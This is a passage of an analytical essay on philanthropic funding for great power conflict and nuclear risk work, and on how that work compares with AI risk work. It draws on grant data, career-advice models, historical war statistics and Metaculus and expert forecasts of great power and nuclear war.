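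MacArthur aimed for stronger international nuclear rules and institutions by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. An outside evaluation in 2020 found that its grantees had done useful work, including helping to keep channels between governments open, but found no clear route to either goal. *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, by Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, gives the same reason for MacArthur's decision to leave the nuclear field. MacArthur spent about $30 million more as it left.

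MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) describes MacArthur as the largest funder left in the field at the time. MacArthur gave ten core organisations a total of $12.8 million in parting support, and nearly half found some replacement money. Most worried whether they could keep working as before. A few grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave. MacArthur was closing several other programmes as well, but grantees told Inside Philanthropy, in *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, that nuclear security suffered most because it had so few other funders.

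Longtermists lost a possible replacement funder in 2022. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched that February and listed great power relations among its areas of interest. FTX went bankrupt in November, which ended the fund. AI safety groups also lost a major donor, so the collapse was a shock to the whole movement.

The US government then cut its own institutions. In March 2025 the Trump administration took over the US Institute of Peace, which Congress had been funding at about $55 million a year, and dismissed nearly all of its staff. The same month Trump ordered the Wilson Center, a foreign policy institute in Washington, to shrink to the legal minimum. The administration said its purpose was to reduce the federal bureaucracy. Much of the peace institute's work was on civil wars and fragile states, so only part of the loss affected work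 on war between great powers.

Cuts to foreign aid gave donors another emergency to consider. After the United States suspended aid in early 2025, Founders Pledge set up a Rapid Response Fund that raised more than $13 million in six months, nearly eight times what the organization's catastrophic risks fund paid out all year.

### The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers

In April 2025 some of the remaining funders (the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Founders Pledge, Longview, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor) announced a joint effort of up to $10.2 million over two years, including up to $4 million from Carnegie. Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) presents the effort partly as a response to dwindling support for nuclear research and training. The full amount would come to about $5 million a year, less than a third of what MacArthur used to give.

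AI was part of the case made for the idea. The announcement invited funders concerned with "emerging and disruptive technologies", and a Carnegie programme officer told Axios that such technologies were complicating nuclear threats (*Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025).

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that the consortium's members chose 12 projects from nearly 500 applications and gave them a total of $5.44 million. The largest award, $680,000, went to the Atlantic Council for work on deterrence and managing escalation, including wargames about limited nuclear strikes. Other awards went to projects that estimate China's nuclear materials, model the effects of a nuclear war, and study whether deterrence can recover after failing once.

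None of the 12 projects has AI as its main subject. The closest is a University of Pennsylvania project on confidence-building between the United States and China, which covers emerging technologies in general. It received $385,000, or 7% of the total. Search for Common Ground will use AI agents, but only as a tool to simulate escalation. Three projects on nuclear weapons in space received a quarter of the money. These funders advertised AI as a theme but mostly paid for nuclear work.

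Carnegie's other grants followed the same pattern. Of the 20 nuclear grants it announced in January 2026, eight of them through the Consortium, only one was mainly about AI. That grant gave $400,000 to a programme that teaches nuclear policy specialists about AI and AI specialists about nuclear policy.

Founders Pledge co-founded the Consortium but contributed to only one of the 12 awards, with $40,000 for Inter Mediate. Longview supported ten. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the promising proposals at more than $68 million, of which the Consortium funded about 8%. This is better evidence of a funding shortage than any comparison with AI budgets, though the Longview staff who judged the proposals promising want to raise more money for the field.

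Longview's nuclear fund treats AI as one concern among several. Its first focus area is how new military technologies, particularly AI, affect deterrence. Its second is arms control now that New START, the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia, has expired. The fund supports Track 1.5 and Track II talks, research, and training.

A second round of Consortium grants is due by winter 2026. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) states that the members don't usually favour meetings unless the organisers can specify how these will produce measurable changes in policy or practice. Track II dialogues could lose out under this rule, whether or not they mention AI, because their main benefit may be that two people know each other when a crisis comes, which is hard to measure.

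Funding for peace work with no AI component still exists. In October 2026 the Andrew Carnegie Foundation, formerly the Carnegie Corporation, invited proposals for mediation and peacebuilding, with grants of $500,000 to $1.5 million. Its *International Program Call for Proposals* (2026) gives preference to work in which the United States is a central party and does not mention AI as a theme. But it prioritises violent conflicts with a real opening for peace, which may favour work on current wars over preventing new ones.

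### How much of the change AI explains

Some funding for peace work moved to AI, some ended for other reasons, and concern about AI brought in new donors. These changes happened at about the same time, so they are easy to confuse.

Little money demonstrably moved to AI work. In the Founders Pledge fund, diplomacy between rivals lost perhaps half a million dollars between 2025 and 2026, while general AI work gained about as much. MacArthur's departure from nuclear funding removed more than thirty times that sum each year. Its 2020 decision to leave, rather than AI, explains most of the difference between nuclear funding in 2018 and now.

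Most of the AI money seems to be new. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that total giving rose by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion, and that nearly every one of its funds would have a larger budget in 2026. Donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled their contributions, to over $200 million. An organisation expanding almost all its funds doesn't have to cut one cause to fund another. The letter also says that the AI boom seemed likely to produce a surge of philanthropy, so some of these donors may have money to give because of AI.

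Some of the new money also went to diplomacy. Donors gave the Founders Pledge fund $8.25 million in 2025, about three-quarters of all it had ever received. In a testimonial for Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, one donor, the entrepreneur Jean-Baptiste Rudelle, named both advanced AI and rising geopolitical tension as reasons for giving. A single testimonial chosen by a fundraiser is weak evidence, but it fits the pattern of the grants. The American and Chinese experts whom INHR brings together might have had no sponsor if they had met to discuss a subject such as fishing rights.

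### What would have been funded otherwise

INHR received its $200,000 for talks about AI. Without AI, the fund's managers might have paid the same people to talk about Taiwan, supported a nuclear project, or kept the money, or they might never have received it. The grant list includes only what the managers chose, and there are few records of what they turned down because Founders Pledge generally takes no applications and asks charities not to send them.

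The fund had $7.46 million in hand on December 3, 2025, more than four times what it gave away that year. Much of this had arrived recently, and the managers planned to spend most of it over the following quarters. Still, lack of money wasn't what held back nuclear dialogues in late 2025, and AI grants that year had not left the fund unable to pay for talks about Taiwan.

The managers' time may have been scarcer than their money. They pride themselves on designing projects that don't yet exist, which takes months of work with the people who will run them. Coefficient Giving, which has far more money, also describes staff time as its main constraint. If a grantmaker spends the spring on tests for the AI Office, a new dialogue with China may not get designed, and that loss doesn't appear in any accounts.

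The Consortium comes closest to allowing a comparison, because it published data on what its nearly 500 applicants proposed. Researchers could check whether AI proposals did better or worse than the rest. But they would still miss any organiser who wanted to hold talks about Taiwan, saw where the money was, and applied to an AI funder with a different agenda.

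## Calculations comparing work on tension with work on AI

A grantmaker who chose an AI project over a dialogue about Taiwan could cite published estimates of where the danger comes from. The main ones predate the shift towards AI and already centred on new technology, including AI.

### Where the risk was supposed to come from

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord guessed that great power war accounted for about a tenth of existential risk over the next hundred years. He put the total risk at about one in six, the figure given in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, so war's share was more than one and a half percentage points. Because Ord treated war as a risk factor, this share includes disasters that a war would only make more likely.

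Founders Pledge calibrated its 2021 five-pathway model against the few estimates others had made. The model attributed most of the risk to failed cooperation and emerging technologies such as AI, both of which can do damage without a war.

This finding shaped the advice to donors. Founders Pledge thought philanthropists already funded nuclear issues better than emerging technologies, so it encouraged them to pay for research and diplomacy on the latter. In 2024 it helped fund unofficial talks about frontier AI, which was roughly what it had recommended three years earlier.

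Clare published a version of the 2021 model as *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022). He sorted the dangers into tension that worsens other risks, war that causes a catastrophe directly, and war that leaves humanity exposed to a later disaster. He then multiplied the probabilities along each chain of events.

The technology chain has three steps. Clare thought it more likely than not that someone would invent a transformative military technology this century. He gave a 30–70% chance that states would deploy it if a great power war broke out, and 5–30% if none did. He put the chance that deployment would then cause an existential catastrophe at 0.5–25% in wartime and 0.1–15% otherwise. For example, wartime values of 60%, 50% and 5% for the three steps multiply to 1.5%, which must then be multiplied by the chance of a war.

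Clare's estimates for the other chains were much smaller. For a permanent dictatorship after a war, he multiplied a 1% chance that a totalitarian victor would take over the world by a 1% chance that nobody could ever dislodge it, or one in 10,000 if the war happens. His total for all the chains was 1–2% by 2100, and more than 99% of it came through new technology.

The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Clare left the effect of tension on cooperation out of the calculation because he was too unsure about it, although Founders Pledge had found that failed cooperation was one of the two biggest sources of risk. His ranges for technology are also so wide that the result depends mostly on where he set them. He reported that several academics he consulted "kind of hated" the model, partly because it left out rogue states and feedback loops, such as new weapons raising tension.

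Clare's "new technology" covers AI, engineered pathogens, directed-energy weapons and things nobody has thought of yet. He called AI's share of the risk a key question but did not try to answer it. So before the merger, the case for great power work relied on AI as the leading example of a wider class of dangerous inventions.

A later Founders Pledge study, *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, treated technology competition itself as the "root driver". Such competition pushes governments to race for military superiority, makes them paranoid about their rivals and leads them to build secretive bureaucracies. Founders Pledge traced seven effects and grouped them under a higher risk of war, a higher risk of accidents, and the spread of dangerous technologies. It was unsure how large the effects were and whether some were good or bad overall. It worried most about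 tractability, because states have strong reasons to compete and people inside them gain from encouraging competition.

Founders Pledge set out to investigate a claim, which it traced to MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), that most of the risk humanity faces comes from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers. "Most" is at least five times Ord's estimate of a tenth. Some of the gap comes from counting cold wars, which adds the risk from arms races and failed treaties to the risk from fighting. The two figures also measure different things, because the claim can include catastrophes that happen during a cold war but not because of it, which ending the cold war would not have prevented.

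### Five risks at once, ten times harder

In the 80,000 Hours profile, Clare turned these ideas into career advice. He listed conventional fighting, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, AI and future inventions as possible sources of catastrophe. Easing tension reduces all five risks at once. But he guessed that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least 10 times harder than reducing a specific risk by the same amount.

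The comparison fits in one line:

value of tension work relative to specific work = (total risk affected ÷ the one risk) ÷ difficulty

If the five risks are equal, work on tension affects five times as much risk as work on any one of them. Dividing 5 by 10 gives 0.5, so an hour spent on tension is worth half an hour spent on a specific risk. This roughly matches Clare's conclusion that people should choose tension only if their personal fit would make them at least two or three times more effective at it.

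Equal shares are a simplifying assumption, though. Clare used them elsewhere in the profile, where he supposed that each of the five adds about 0.005% to the chance of extinction this century, for a total of one in 4,000. A year earlier, he had attributed nearly all of the risk to new technology.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes up 80% of the total and the other four risks 5% each. Tension work now affects only 1.25 times as much risk as AI work does, and 1.25 ÷ 10 = 0.125. Someone would have to be eight times better at tension work than at AI work to justify choosing it. But compared with work on one of the 5% risks, tension work affects 20 times as much risk, and 20 ÷ 10 = 2. A larger share for AI therefore makes general diplomacy look worse relative to AI work and better relative to biosecurity.

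Even these figures overstate the value of work on tension, because they were calculated as if all of each risk depended on relations between the great powers. Diplomacy can't prevent a leak from a careless laboratory in a peaceful country, for example, but biosecurity work can. Clare supposed that about half the existential risk from nuclear weapons comes from escalation in a major conflict. If the same were true of every risk, all the ratios would halve.

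| Comparison | Risk affected ÷ the one risk | Ratio, if tension is 10 times harder | If only half of each risk depends on tension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tension against one of five equal risks | 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Tension against AI, with AI at 80% (illustration) | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.06 |
| Tension against a 5% risk, with AI at 80% (illustration) | 20 | 2 | 1 |

With Ord's tenth in place of a half, tension work loses in every row.

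The factor of 10 matters at least as much as the shares, but Clare says it is a guess and doesn't derive it from anything. He calls the calculation very rough and says he could easily be wrong. His example of a specific risk was a biotech catastrophe, for which people have fairly concrete plans, such as better control of dangerous agents. Nobody has a comparably clear plan for AI. If AI risk is five times harder to reduce than biological risk, then tension is only twice as hard to reduce as AI risk, and the ratio in the illustration rises from 0.125 to about 0.63. But Clare's figure is "at least 10", so the factor could also be 50, which would lower the ratio.

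The list of five also overlaps with great power work. Conventional war between great powers was never a separate specialism that someone could choose instead. Since June 2025, 80,000 Hours has treated nuclear weapons as part of great power conflict, so a nuclear expert now seems to belong on both sides of the comparison.

### Counting the people

Clare's other main reason for ranking war lower was that so many people already work on it. He assumed that the US government employs about 250,000 people on issues broadly related to great power war and that 5% of their effort goes to the problems in his profile, the equivalent of 12,500 people. Another 10,000 people in think tanks and universities, at the same 5%, add 500. He thought including other countries might double or triple the total.

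His figure of 400 people for AI risk came from a much narrower count. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023), Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours had just raised his estimate to 400 people, from 300 full-time equivalents. He counted people working directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, about three-quarters of them in technical research, and gave a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. So even in 2023 the ratio could have been anywhere from 13:1 to 65:1.

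80,000 Hours has since published several newer figures:

- 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* has about 1,000 people on AI alignment and control, with only tens on many other AI risks.
- 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* cites a 2025 count of 1,100, calls it a possible undercount because it covers only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety, and estimates "a few thousand".
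- 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* has fewer than 10,000.

These figures are compatible if they rest on different definitions. If "a few thousand" is taken as 3,000, a middling reading, the ratio falls from about 32 to 1 to about 4 to 1. Adding the rest of the world to the war side raises it to between 9 and 13 to 1.

The definitions affect the comparison more than the growth does. Clare acknowledged that probably only a small number of the people working on great power war concentrate on worst cases such as extinction. If that were one in 20 of his 13,000 (again only an illustration), there would be 650, and the worst wars would now be more neglected than AI risk. That count is too narrow, because a diplomat who keeps a border quarrel quiet lowers the risk of an extreme war without ever thinking about one. Still, a field can have many people overall and very few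 planning for what happens after the first nuclear strike.

Crowding may also be part of the reason Clare thought tension was 10 times harder to reduce. If it were the whole reason, and each new worker's contribution shrank in proportion to the number already there, growth in the AI field from 400 people to 3,000 would cut the factor from 10 to about 1.3. Tension work would then beat work on one of five equal risks by almost four to one, and would nearly match AI work even if AI made up 80% of the total risk. The real change must be smaller, because some of the growth comes from a looser definition of the field. Clare also thought war was hard to prevent because nobody knows which policies work, and hiring more AI researchers doesn't change that.

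The neglectedness argument is therefore weaker, though more people probably still work on great power relations than on AI risk. A ratio of 30 to one is no longer a good reason to send someone into AI. 80,000 Hours would now have to rely mainly on the size and urgency of AI risk, and on its hope that the problem is easier to solve.

### One lever on many risks

The best argument for working on tension is that specialists can guard only against dangers already identified. Before the first tests, many strategists and scientists were unsure whether nuclear weapons would work. An expert on poison gas in 1935 could have done little about nuclear weapons, whereas better relations between the powers would have helped with both gas and nuclear weapons. After the Second World War, governments seriously discussed a plan for the United States to hand its atomic bombs to the United Nations, which would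 have controlled the world's production of nuclear material. The plan failed, but it suggests that rivals can do much more when they trust each other.

The same reasoning applies to known dangers that need joint action, such as pandemics and advanced AI, which Clare mentioned in his article on Ukraine for 80,000 Hours. Even on Clare's own account, general work is the better choice if rivalry drives most of the danger from new weapons and there are good ways to reduce it.

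Because the calculation is a ratio of existential risks, it also leaves out most of what people ordinarily mean by the harm of war. Scientific American's *‘Longtermism’ Movement Misses the Importance of War* criticizes MacAskill for concentrating on great power war and neglecting the dead and maimed, the refugees, and the more than $2 trillion a year spent on preparing to fight. A donor who gives these harms some weight should value tension work more highly than the table suggests.

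The usual reply is that work on great power tension may have no effect. The AI governance scholar Allan Dafoe (2022) agrees that security competition between great powers can create existential risks, but he places it among the hardest dynamics to govern. He thinks avoiding the worst risks may ultimately require strong global institutions of a kind nobody has built. Scholars also disagree about what keeps the peace, and nobody knows much about how well even the best forecasters can predict a policy's long-run effects.

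Efforts to reduce the risk of war can also increase it. Some researchers think nuclear arsenals have made major wars less likely, because both sides would be destroyed, and small wars more likely, because leaders expect them to stay small. Arsenals also raise the number of people a war could kill. An adviser who persuaded a government to cut its nuclear weapons might therefore raise or lower the total risk, and Clare says it is hard to tell which. He suggests that people in this field try to improve decisions case by case instead of campaigning for a doctrine.

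Work on a specific risk is often easier to plan than work on preventing war. To stop a desperate government from releasing an engineered pathogen, one could try to prevent the war that makes it desperate or work on how states control such pathogens. The second approach does nothing about nuclear weapons or AI, but there are concrete proposals for it. A commenter on *Great power conflict problem profile summary and highlights* suggested helping countries outside the war survive the loss of trade, food and fuel. This would not stop the killing, but it would also help after a volcanic winter or a pandemic, and it doesn't depend on American or Chinese leaders acting responsibly.

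The risk of backfiring is a stronger argument against some peace work than against the whole field. It applies fully to lobbying for or against a larger arsenal, but much less to arranging a hotline or a meeting of retired officials. For this reason, Founders Pledge looked for projects with little downside in 2021 and recommended Track II talks. AI policy can also backfire. American export controls on chips might slow a dangerous race, but they might also convince Chinese leaders that they have to win it.

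80,000 Hours now makes a version of the one-lever argument for AI. It says that AI might affect every other problem on its list, and that a badly managed AI transition could lead to a great power war. If that is right, making AI safer also makes war less likely, and some of the benefit that the ratio now attributes only to diplomacy should be counted as a benefit of AI work. But if rivalry makes governments and companies cut corners on AI, then reducing tension also makes AI safer, and diplomacy should be credited with some of that benefit.

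Talks between American and Chinese experts about AI are partly work on tension and partly work on AI, because they apply diplomacy to the largest risk in the illustration. Founders Pledge recommended roughly this in 2021. Clare's factor of 10 is for conflict in general, and nobody has published a comparable guess for talks about AI. Such talks could be easier than settling the status of Taiwan, or just as hard if each government believes that the other is about to pull ahead.

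## Past wars and forecasts of the next one

Talks about AI may be worth funding for their effects on AI, but work on Taiwan or the China–India border needs a justification that would hold even if AI had no effect on the risk of war. The obvious places to look for one are the record of past wars and forecasts of the next.

### Two wars a century

Great powers have fought about two major wars per century over the past 500 years. In its simplest estimate, 80,000 Hours treats this as a constant risk of 2% a year. The chance of getting from 2023 to 2100 without such a war is then 0.98 to the power of 77, or about 20%, so the chance of at least one is about 80%. At the same rate, the world would get through 80 years without a major war about one time in five, so the peace since World War II would have been only moderately lucky.

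The count is debatable. The political scientist Jack Levy compared seven studies of these wars, and their average was only 1.5 per century, partly because one left out World War II. At that rate, there would be a 30% chance of 80 years of peace and about a 69% chance of a war by 2100.

Clare adjusted the simple estimate by mixing two possibilities. Either the risk is still 2% a year, or something changed after 1945 and cut it by 80%, to 0.4%. He started with 65% confidence that nothing had changed. But 77 years without a major war are much more probable if the risk is low (73%) than if it is high (21%), so he lowered that confidence to 35%, leaving 65% for the lower risk. Averaging the two possibilities with these weights gives a 45% chance of a great power war by 2100. The starting confidence matters less than one might expect, since starting at 80% gives a 55% chance of war and starting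 at 40% gives 35%.

80,000 Hours says that if the risk is constant, a 45% chance of war by 2100 means a 22% chance by 2050. This is slightly too high; a constant risk gives 1 − 0.55^(27/77), or about 19%. Clare's mixture of two possibilities gives about 21%, because if the risk is high, the war will probably come early.

A bigger problem is that the calculation and the forecast cover different kinds of war. The figure of two per century refers to what Levy calls general wars, which involve at least two-thirds of the great powers and kill more than 1,000 soldiers per million people. Clare's one-in-three forecast covers any war between great powers with 1,000 battle deaths in a year.

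By that looser definition, there has been no 80-year peace, because American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea, and China and India fought in 1962. Two such wars in 78 years would imply about a 50% chance of another between 2023 and 2050. China and India were arguably not yet great powers in 1962, and excluding that war lowers the chance to about 29%. Clare's forecast is within this range, but one or two wars are very little evidence. China had no nuclear weapons in either war, and two nuclear-armed great powers have never fought each other on that scale.

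### Whether war has declined

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that the long peace is more than luck. People who agree usually attribute it to nuclear deterrence, trade, international institutions and democracy. The share of countries that are democracies rose from under 10% in 1945 to about 50%, and the value of world exports grew almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014.

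Not all of these explanations apply to peace between great powers. Democracies almost never fight each other, but the Soviet Union wasn't one, and neither China nor Russia is one today. Trade was at a record high just before World War I. The political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated that moving from very low to very high economic interdependence cuts the risk of a deadly dispute between two countries by about a third. That is too little to account for 80 years of peace between great powers, and nuclear deterrence is the strongest candidate to explain it.

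Bear Braumoeller, another political scientist, disputed the decline in *Only the Dead* (2019). He counted cases in which two states both used force, and adjusted for the number of pairs of states that could plausibly fight. On this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any period since 1800 apart from the world wars, and the rate fell only around the end of the twentieth century. He found no trend in how deadly wars were once they began.

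Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2016) and the computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2018) also found the long peace compatible with an unchanged risk. Clauset calculated that the peace would have to last at least another century to count as a statistically significant trend. By contrast, Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård (2020) studied wars of all sizes, where earlier work had concentrated on the largest, and found that wars had probably become less deadly, with 1950 as the most likely turning point.

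Braumoeller and Clauset both used Correlates of War, a standard dataset that begins in 1816. For years before 1920, it counts a country as a state only if it had diplomatic missions with both Britain and France, so it starts with 23 states, nearly all of them European. Another dataset lists 135 states for the same period. Europe was unusually peaceful in the decades after Napoleon, so comparing Europe then with the whole world now could hide a real decline in war.

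Failing to find a statistically significant decline is weak evidence that there wasn't one, because major wars are so rare that even a large fall in the risk would take a very long time to show up. Clare's split of 65% to 35% is a reasonable way to handle this uncertainty. He thinks it is hard to justify putting less than about 15% on the view that war is as likely as ever, and even 15% would leave a substantial risk.

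### How large a war could get

Correlates of War lists 95 wars between states. The median war killed 8,000 soldiers, but the average is 334,000, because a few wars were enormous. World War II, with almost 17 million battle deaths, accounts for more than half of the total. Statisticians call this pattern a heavy tail, and it means that one more world war could double the average.

The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson found that wars become about a third as common with each tenfold increase in deaths, a pattern called a power law. Braumoeller fitted a power law to the data and estimated that any given war has a one in 200 chance of becoming at least twice as deadly as World War II. Eight billion deaths is about 2.4 tenfold increases beyond that level, and dividing the chance by three for each increase gives roughly one in 2,800. Braumoeller's own estimate for a war that kills everyone was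 one in 3,300.

States have started a war about every two years since 1816. At that rate, there would be 15 wars in 30 years, with a 0.5% chance of extinction, and 50 wars in a century, with a 1.5% chance.

Clare thinks 1.5% is too high and puts the chance of an extinction-level war this century between 0.025% and 1%. The model has errors in both directions. It leaves out civilian deaths and is based partly on wars fought with cannons and horses, so it may understate what modern weapons can do. But it also assumes that the pattern continues far beyond the largest war so far, and it gives every war the same chance of escalating, whether it is between Belize and Guatemala or over Taiwan.

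### A dispute over extinction

Vasco Grilo, a regular writer on the EA Forum, made the most direct challenge in *Can a war cause human extinction?* (2024). Grilo argued that a power law exaggerates the risk of the very worst wars. It gives some probability to wars of any size, but a war can't kill more people than exist, so the true distribution has to drop faster at some point.

Grilo took the number of soldiers who died in war each year from 1816 to 2014, as a share of the world's population, and kept the worst tenth of those years. He fitted up to 111 types of curve to these figures and took the median result from the 100 that fitted best. Assuming that as many civilians die as soldiers, he estimated the risk of extinction through war at about 6 in 100 trillion per year. Clare's earlier estimate of about 1% by 2100 implies an annual risk roughly two billion times higher.

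Most of this gap comes from the choice of curve. When Grilo fitted an ordinary power law to his data, he got an annual risk of 0.0122%, almost exactly what Clare's estimate implies (0.0124%). But 102 of his curves fitted the data almost perfectly, and their estimates ranged from zero to 15.7% per year, a rate that humanity would have been very unlikely to survive for two centuries. The worst year on record killed 0.15% of the world's population in combat, so curves that match the data up to that level can still differ enormously when extended to 100%.

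Grilo consulted Clauset, who objected that a close fit of this kind is a poor test for heavy-tailed data and that Grilo should first have worked out which curves were statistically plausible. Clauset's professional opinion was that calculations like Grilo's "are fun, but they are not science". His own 2018 model gives a 50% chance of a war with a billion battle deaths within the next 1,339 years, or about 5% per century, but he didn't extend it to extinction.

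Some readers thought Grilo was using the wrong kind of evidence. One argued that the same method, applied to deaths in traffic and factory accidents, would "prove" that no machine could ever threaten humanity. People who worry about extinction through war are thinking of nuclear winter or engineered pathogens, neither of which appears in the data. Grilo replied that past wars are a much better guide to future wars than car crashes are to AI, and that the share of the population killed in conflict hasn't changed much over six centuries, even though weapons have improved.

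Another objection was to Grilo's use of the median. Suppose two curves fit equally well, and one implies a risk of one in 10,000 while the other implies one in a trillion. Someone who can't tell which is right should act as if the risk were about one in 20,000, because there is an even chance that the first curve is right. The forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla also preferred the average. Grilo stuck to the median because low estimates barely affect an average. Sevilla's view is more convincing, provided that one first excludes the curves that history has already contradicted.

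Grilo had shown that a risk as high as Clare's requires about a 15% chance that a war that has killed a tenth of humanity in a year goes on to kill everyone. Clare found this chance high, "though perhaps not ludicrously high", and accepted that his estimate of the risk might be about ten times too large, which would lower it to 0.1% by 2100. Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety, who had reviewed Clare's earlier work, also estimated the risk at 0.1%. They put the chance of any great power conflict this century at 23.5%, about half of Clare's 45%.

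### What forecasters expect

Forecasters can take account of present conditions that base rates leave out, such as Taiwan, Ukraine and the state of the world's arsenals. Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' probability estimates, giving more weight to people who have been accurate before. 80,000 Hours relied heavily on Metaculus in 2023, and several of the questions it used now have newer forecasts.

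| What would count | 2023 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| World War III before 2050: at least 10 million deaths, and the countries involved have over 30% of world GDP or over half of world population | 20% (March) | 22–25% (2026) |
| World war before 2151: over 0.5% of humanity killed in a war involving most countries, or over 1% in a somewhat narrower war | 52% (March) | 60% (November 2025) |
| At least one nuclear detonation in war by 2050 | 31% (March) | 20% (December 2024) |
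| War between the US and Russia before 2050, with at least 1,000 battle deaths | 20% (June) | 10% (October 2025) |
| Next war between two of the ten biggest military spenders | Median 2048 (March) | Resolved as April 2024 |

More than 3,000 people have contributed to Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, and their combined forecast has hardly changed since April 2022. It was 22% then, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). Because less time is left before 2050, a similar forecast now implies an annual risk roughly a fifth to a third higher than in 2022.

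The forecast in Stevens (2021) for *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* later fell by half. Only about a tenth of the period had passed, so the shorter time remaining explains little of the drop, and forecasters did become less worried. On Metaculus' *Will a world war begin before 2151?*, they became slightly more worried, but individual forecasts varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 44% to 83%.

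The last row of the table shows why the definition of a great power matters. *When will be the next "Great Power" war?* (Barnett 2020) counted a war between any two of the ten countries that spend most on their militaries. The question resolved in April 2024, although the United States, China, Russia and India had not started fighting one another. Ukraine's military spending had probably grown enough to put it in the top ten, so its war with Russia, already two years old, met the definition. A replacement question defines great powers by GDP, population or a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Its median forecast was April 2045, from only 19 forecasters.

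In June 2023, Metaculus also gave a 17% chance of a war between the United States and China before 2035 and a 19% chance of one between China and India. If these and the 20% for the United States and Russia were independent, the chance of at least one such war by 2050 would be 46%. The combined figure should be lower because one war could set off another, or the same crisis could cause two. Clare's estimate of one in three is a cautious reading of the forecasts he had.

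Forecasts also vary widely with the threshold for conflict. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 49% chance that fighting between the United States and China would kill at least 100 people before 2050, which could happen in a few hours of shooting after a collision at sea. A month later, they gave a 2.5% chance of active warfare between the two countries before 2027. They gave a 10% chance of a Chinese attack on or blockade of Taiwan in 2026, according to Improve the News' *Metaculus*. Together, these forecasts suggest that they expected most crises over Taiwan to stop short of a war between the United States and China.

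Nobody knows how accurate such forecasts are over 25 years. In *Long range subjective probability*, Philip Tetlock and his colleagues checked predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders, and accuracy fell faster on subjects where expertise didn't help. The study covered slow-moving changes, whereas a great power war might develop within a week.

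### What experts expect

Experts have given higher numbers than forecasters, partly because researchers asked them different questions. In the Atlantic Council's Global Foresight 2025 survey, quoted in Improve the News' *Will There Be World War III?*, 40% of respondents expected a world war within ten years. That is the share of people who said yes, not a 40% chance of war, so someone who thought war barely more likely than not counts the same as someone who was certain.

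An older survey, by the Project for the Study of the 21st Century, did ask 50 experts how likely various conflicts were over the following 20 years. Their median estimates were 20% for a conflict between NATO and Russia, 12.5% for China and India, and 10% for the United States and China. Clare gave these estimates little weight because the project didn't name the experts, explain how it had questioned them, or define exactly what would count as a conflict.

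The Forecasting Research Institute published a more careful study, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier geopolitical questions, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. According to the summary, *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, the experts put the risk at 5% and the superforecasters at 1%. Even low probabilities matter, because such an event would kill more people than almost any war in history.

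It isn't clear which group to believe. The superforecasters were more accurate on short-range questions that could be scored, but this one can't be scored before 2045. The experts know more about how the weapons and warning systems work, but people who choose a career in nuclear risk may have been more worried to begin with. The two groups' forecasts differ by a factor of five, and Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study that also compared experts with superforecasters, treats the size of their disagreement as a rough guide to how uncertain the forecasts are.

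Estimates for nuclear wars of any size are higher. Ruhl (2023), in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, combined several and got about 1% a year. He also cites the engineer Martin Hellman's range of 0.1% to 10% a year, which implies a 2% to 89% chance of nuclear war over 21 years. Ruhl calls all of these estimates, including his own, deeply flawed.

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study thought tension between NATO and Russia was the most likely trigger for a nuclear exchange. The most popular policies for lowering the risk were crisis communication networks, such as hotlines, and failsafe reviews, in which a government looks for ways its weapons could go off through error, accident or sabotage. Both are old ideas about nuclear weapons, and neither depends on a view about AI. Their popularity is only a rough sign of how much they would help.

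### How much AI adds

A few forecasts do mention AI. In late 2024, 37 forecasters on Metaculus' question *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* collectively put the chance at 10%, with most answers between 3% and 20%. By October 2025, the forecast was 8%, with 60 forecasters. Metaculus also reports that another group of 34 people gave a 30% chance that nuclear deterrence would no longer hold five years after AGI.

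Measuring AI's contribution would require a second forecast for the same years that assumes AGI doesn't arrive, and there doesn't seem to be one. The nearest substitute is the general forecast of World War III. A 22% chance spread evenly over 25 years is about 5% in any five-year period, so 8% might mean that forecasters consider the years after AGI somewhat more dangerous than average. But different people answered the two questions, and the gap is small compared with the disagreement among them.

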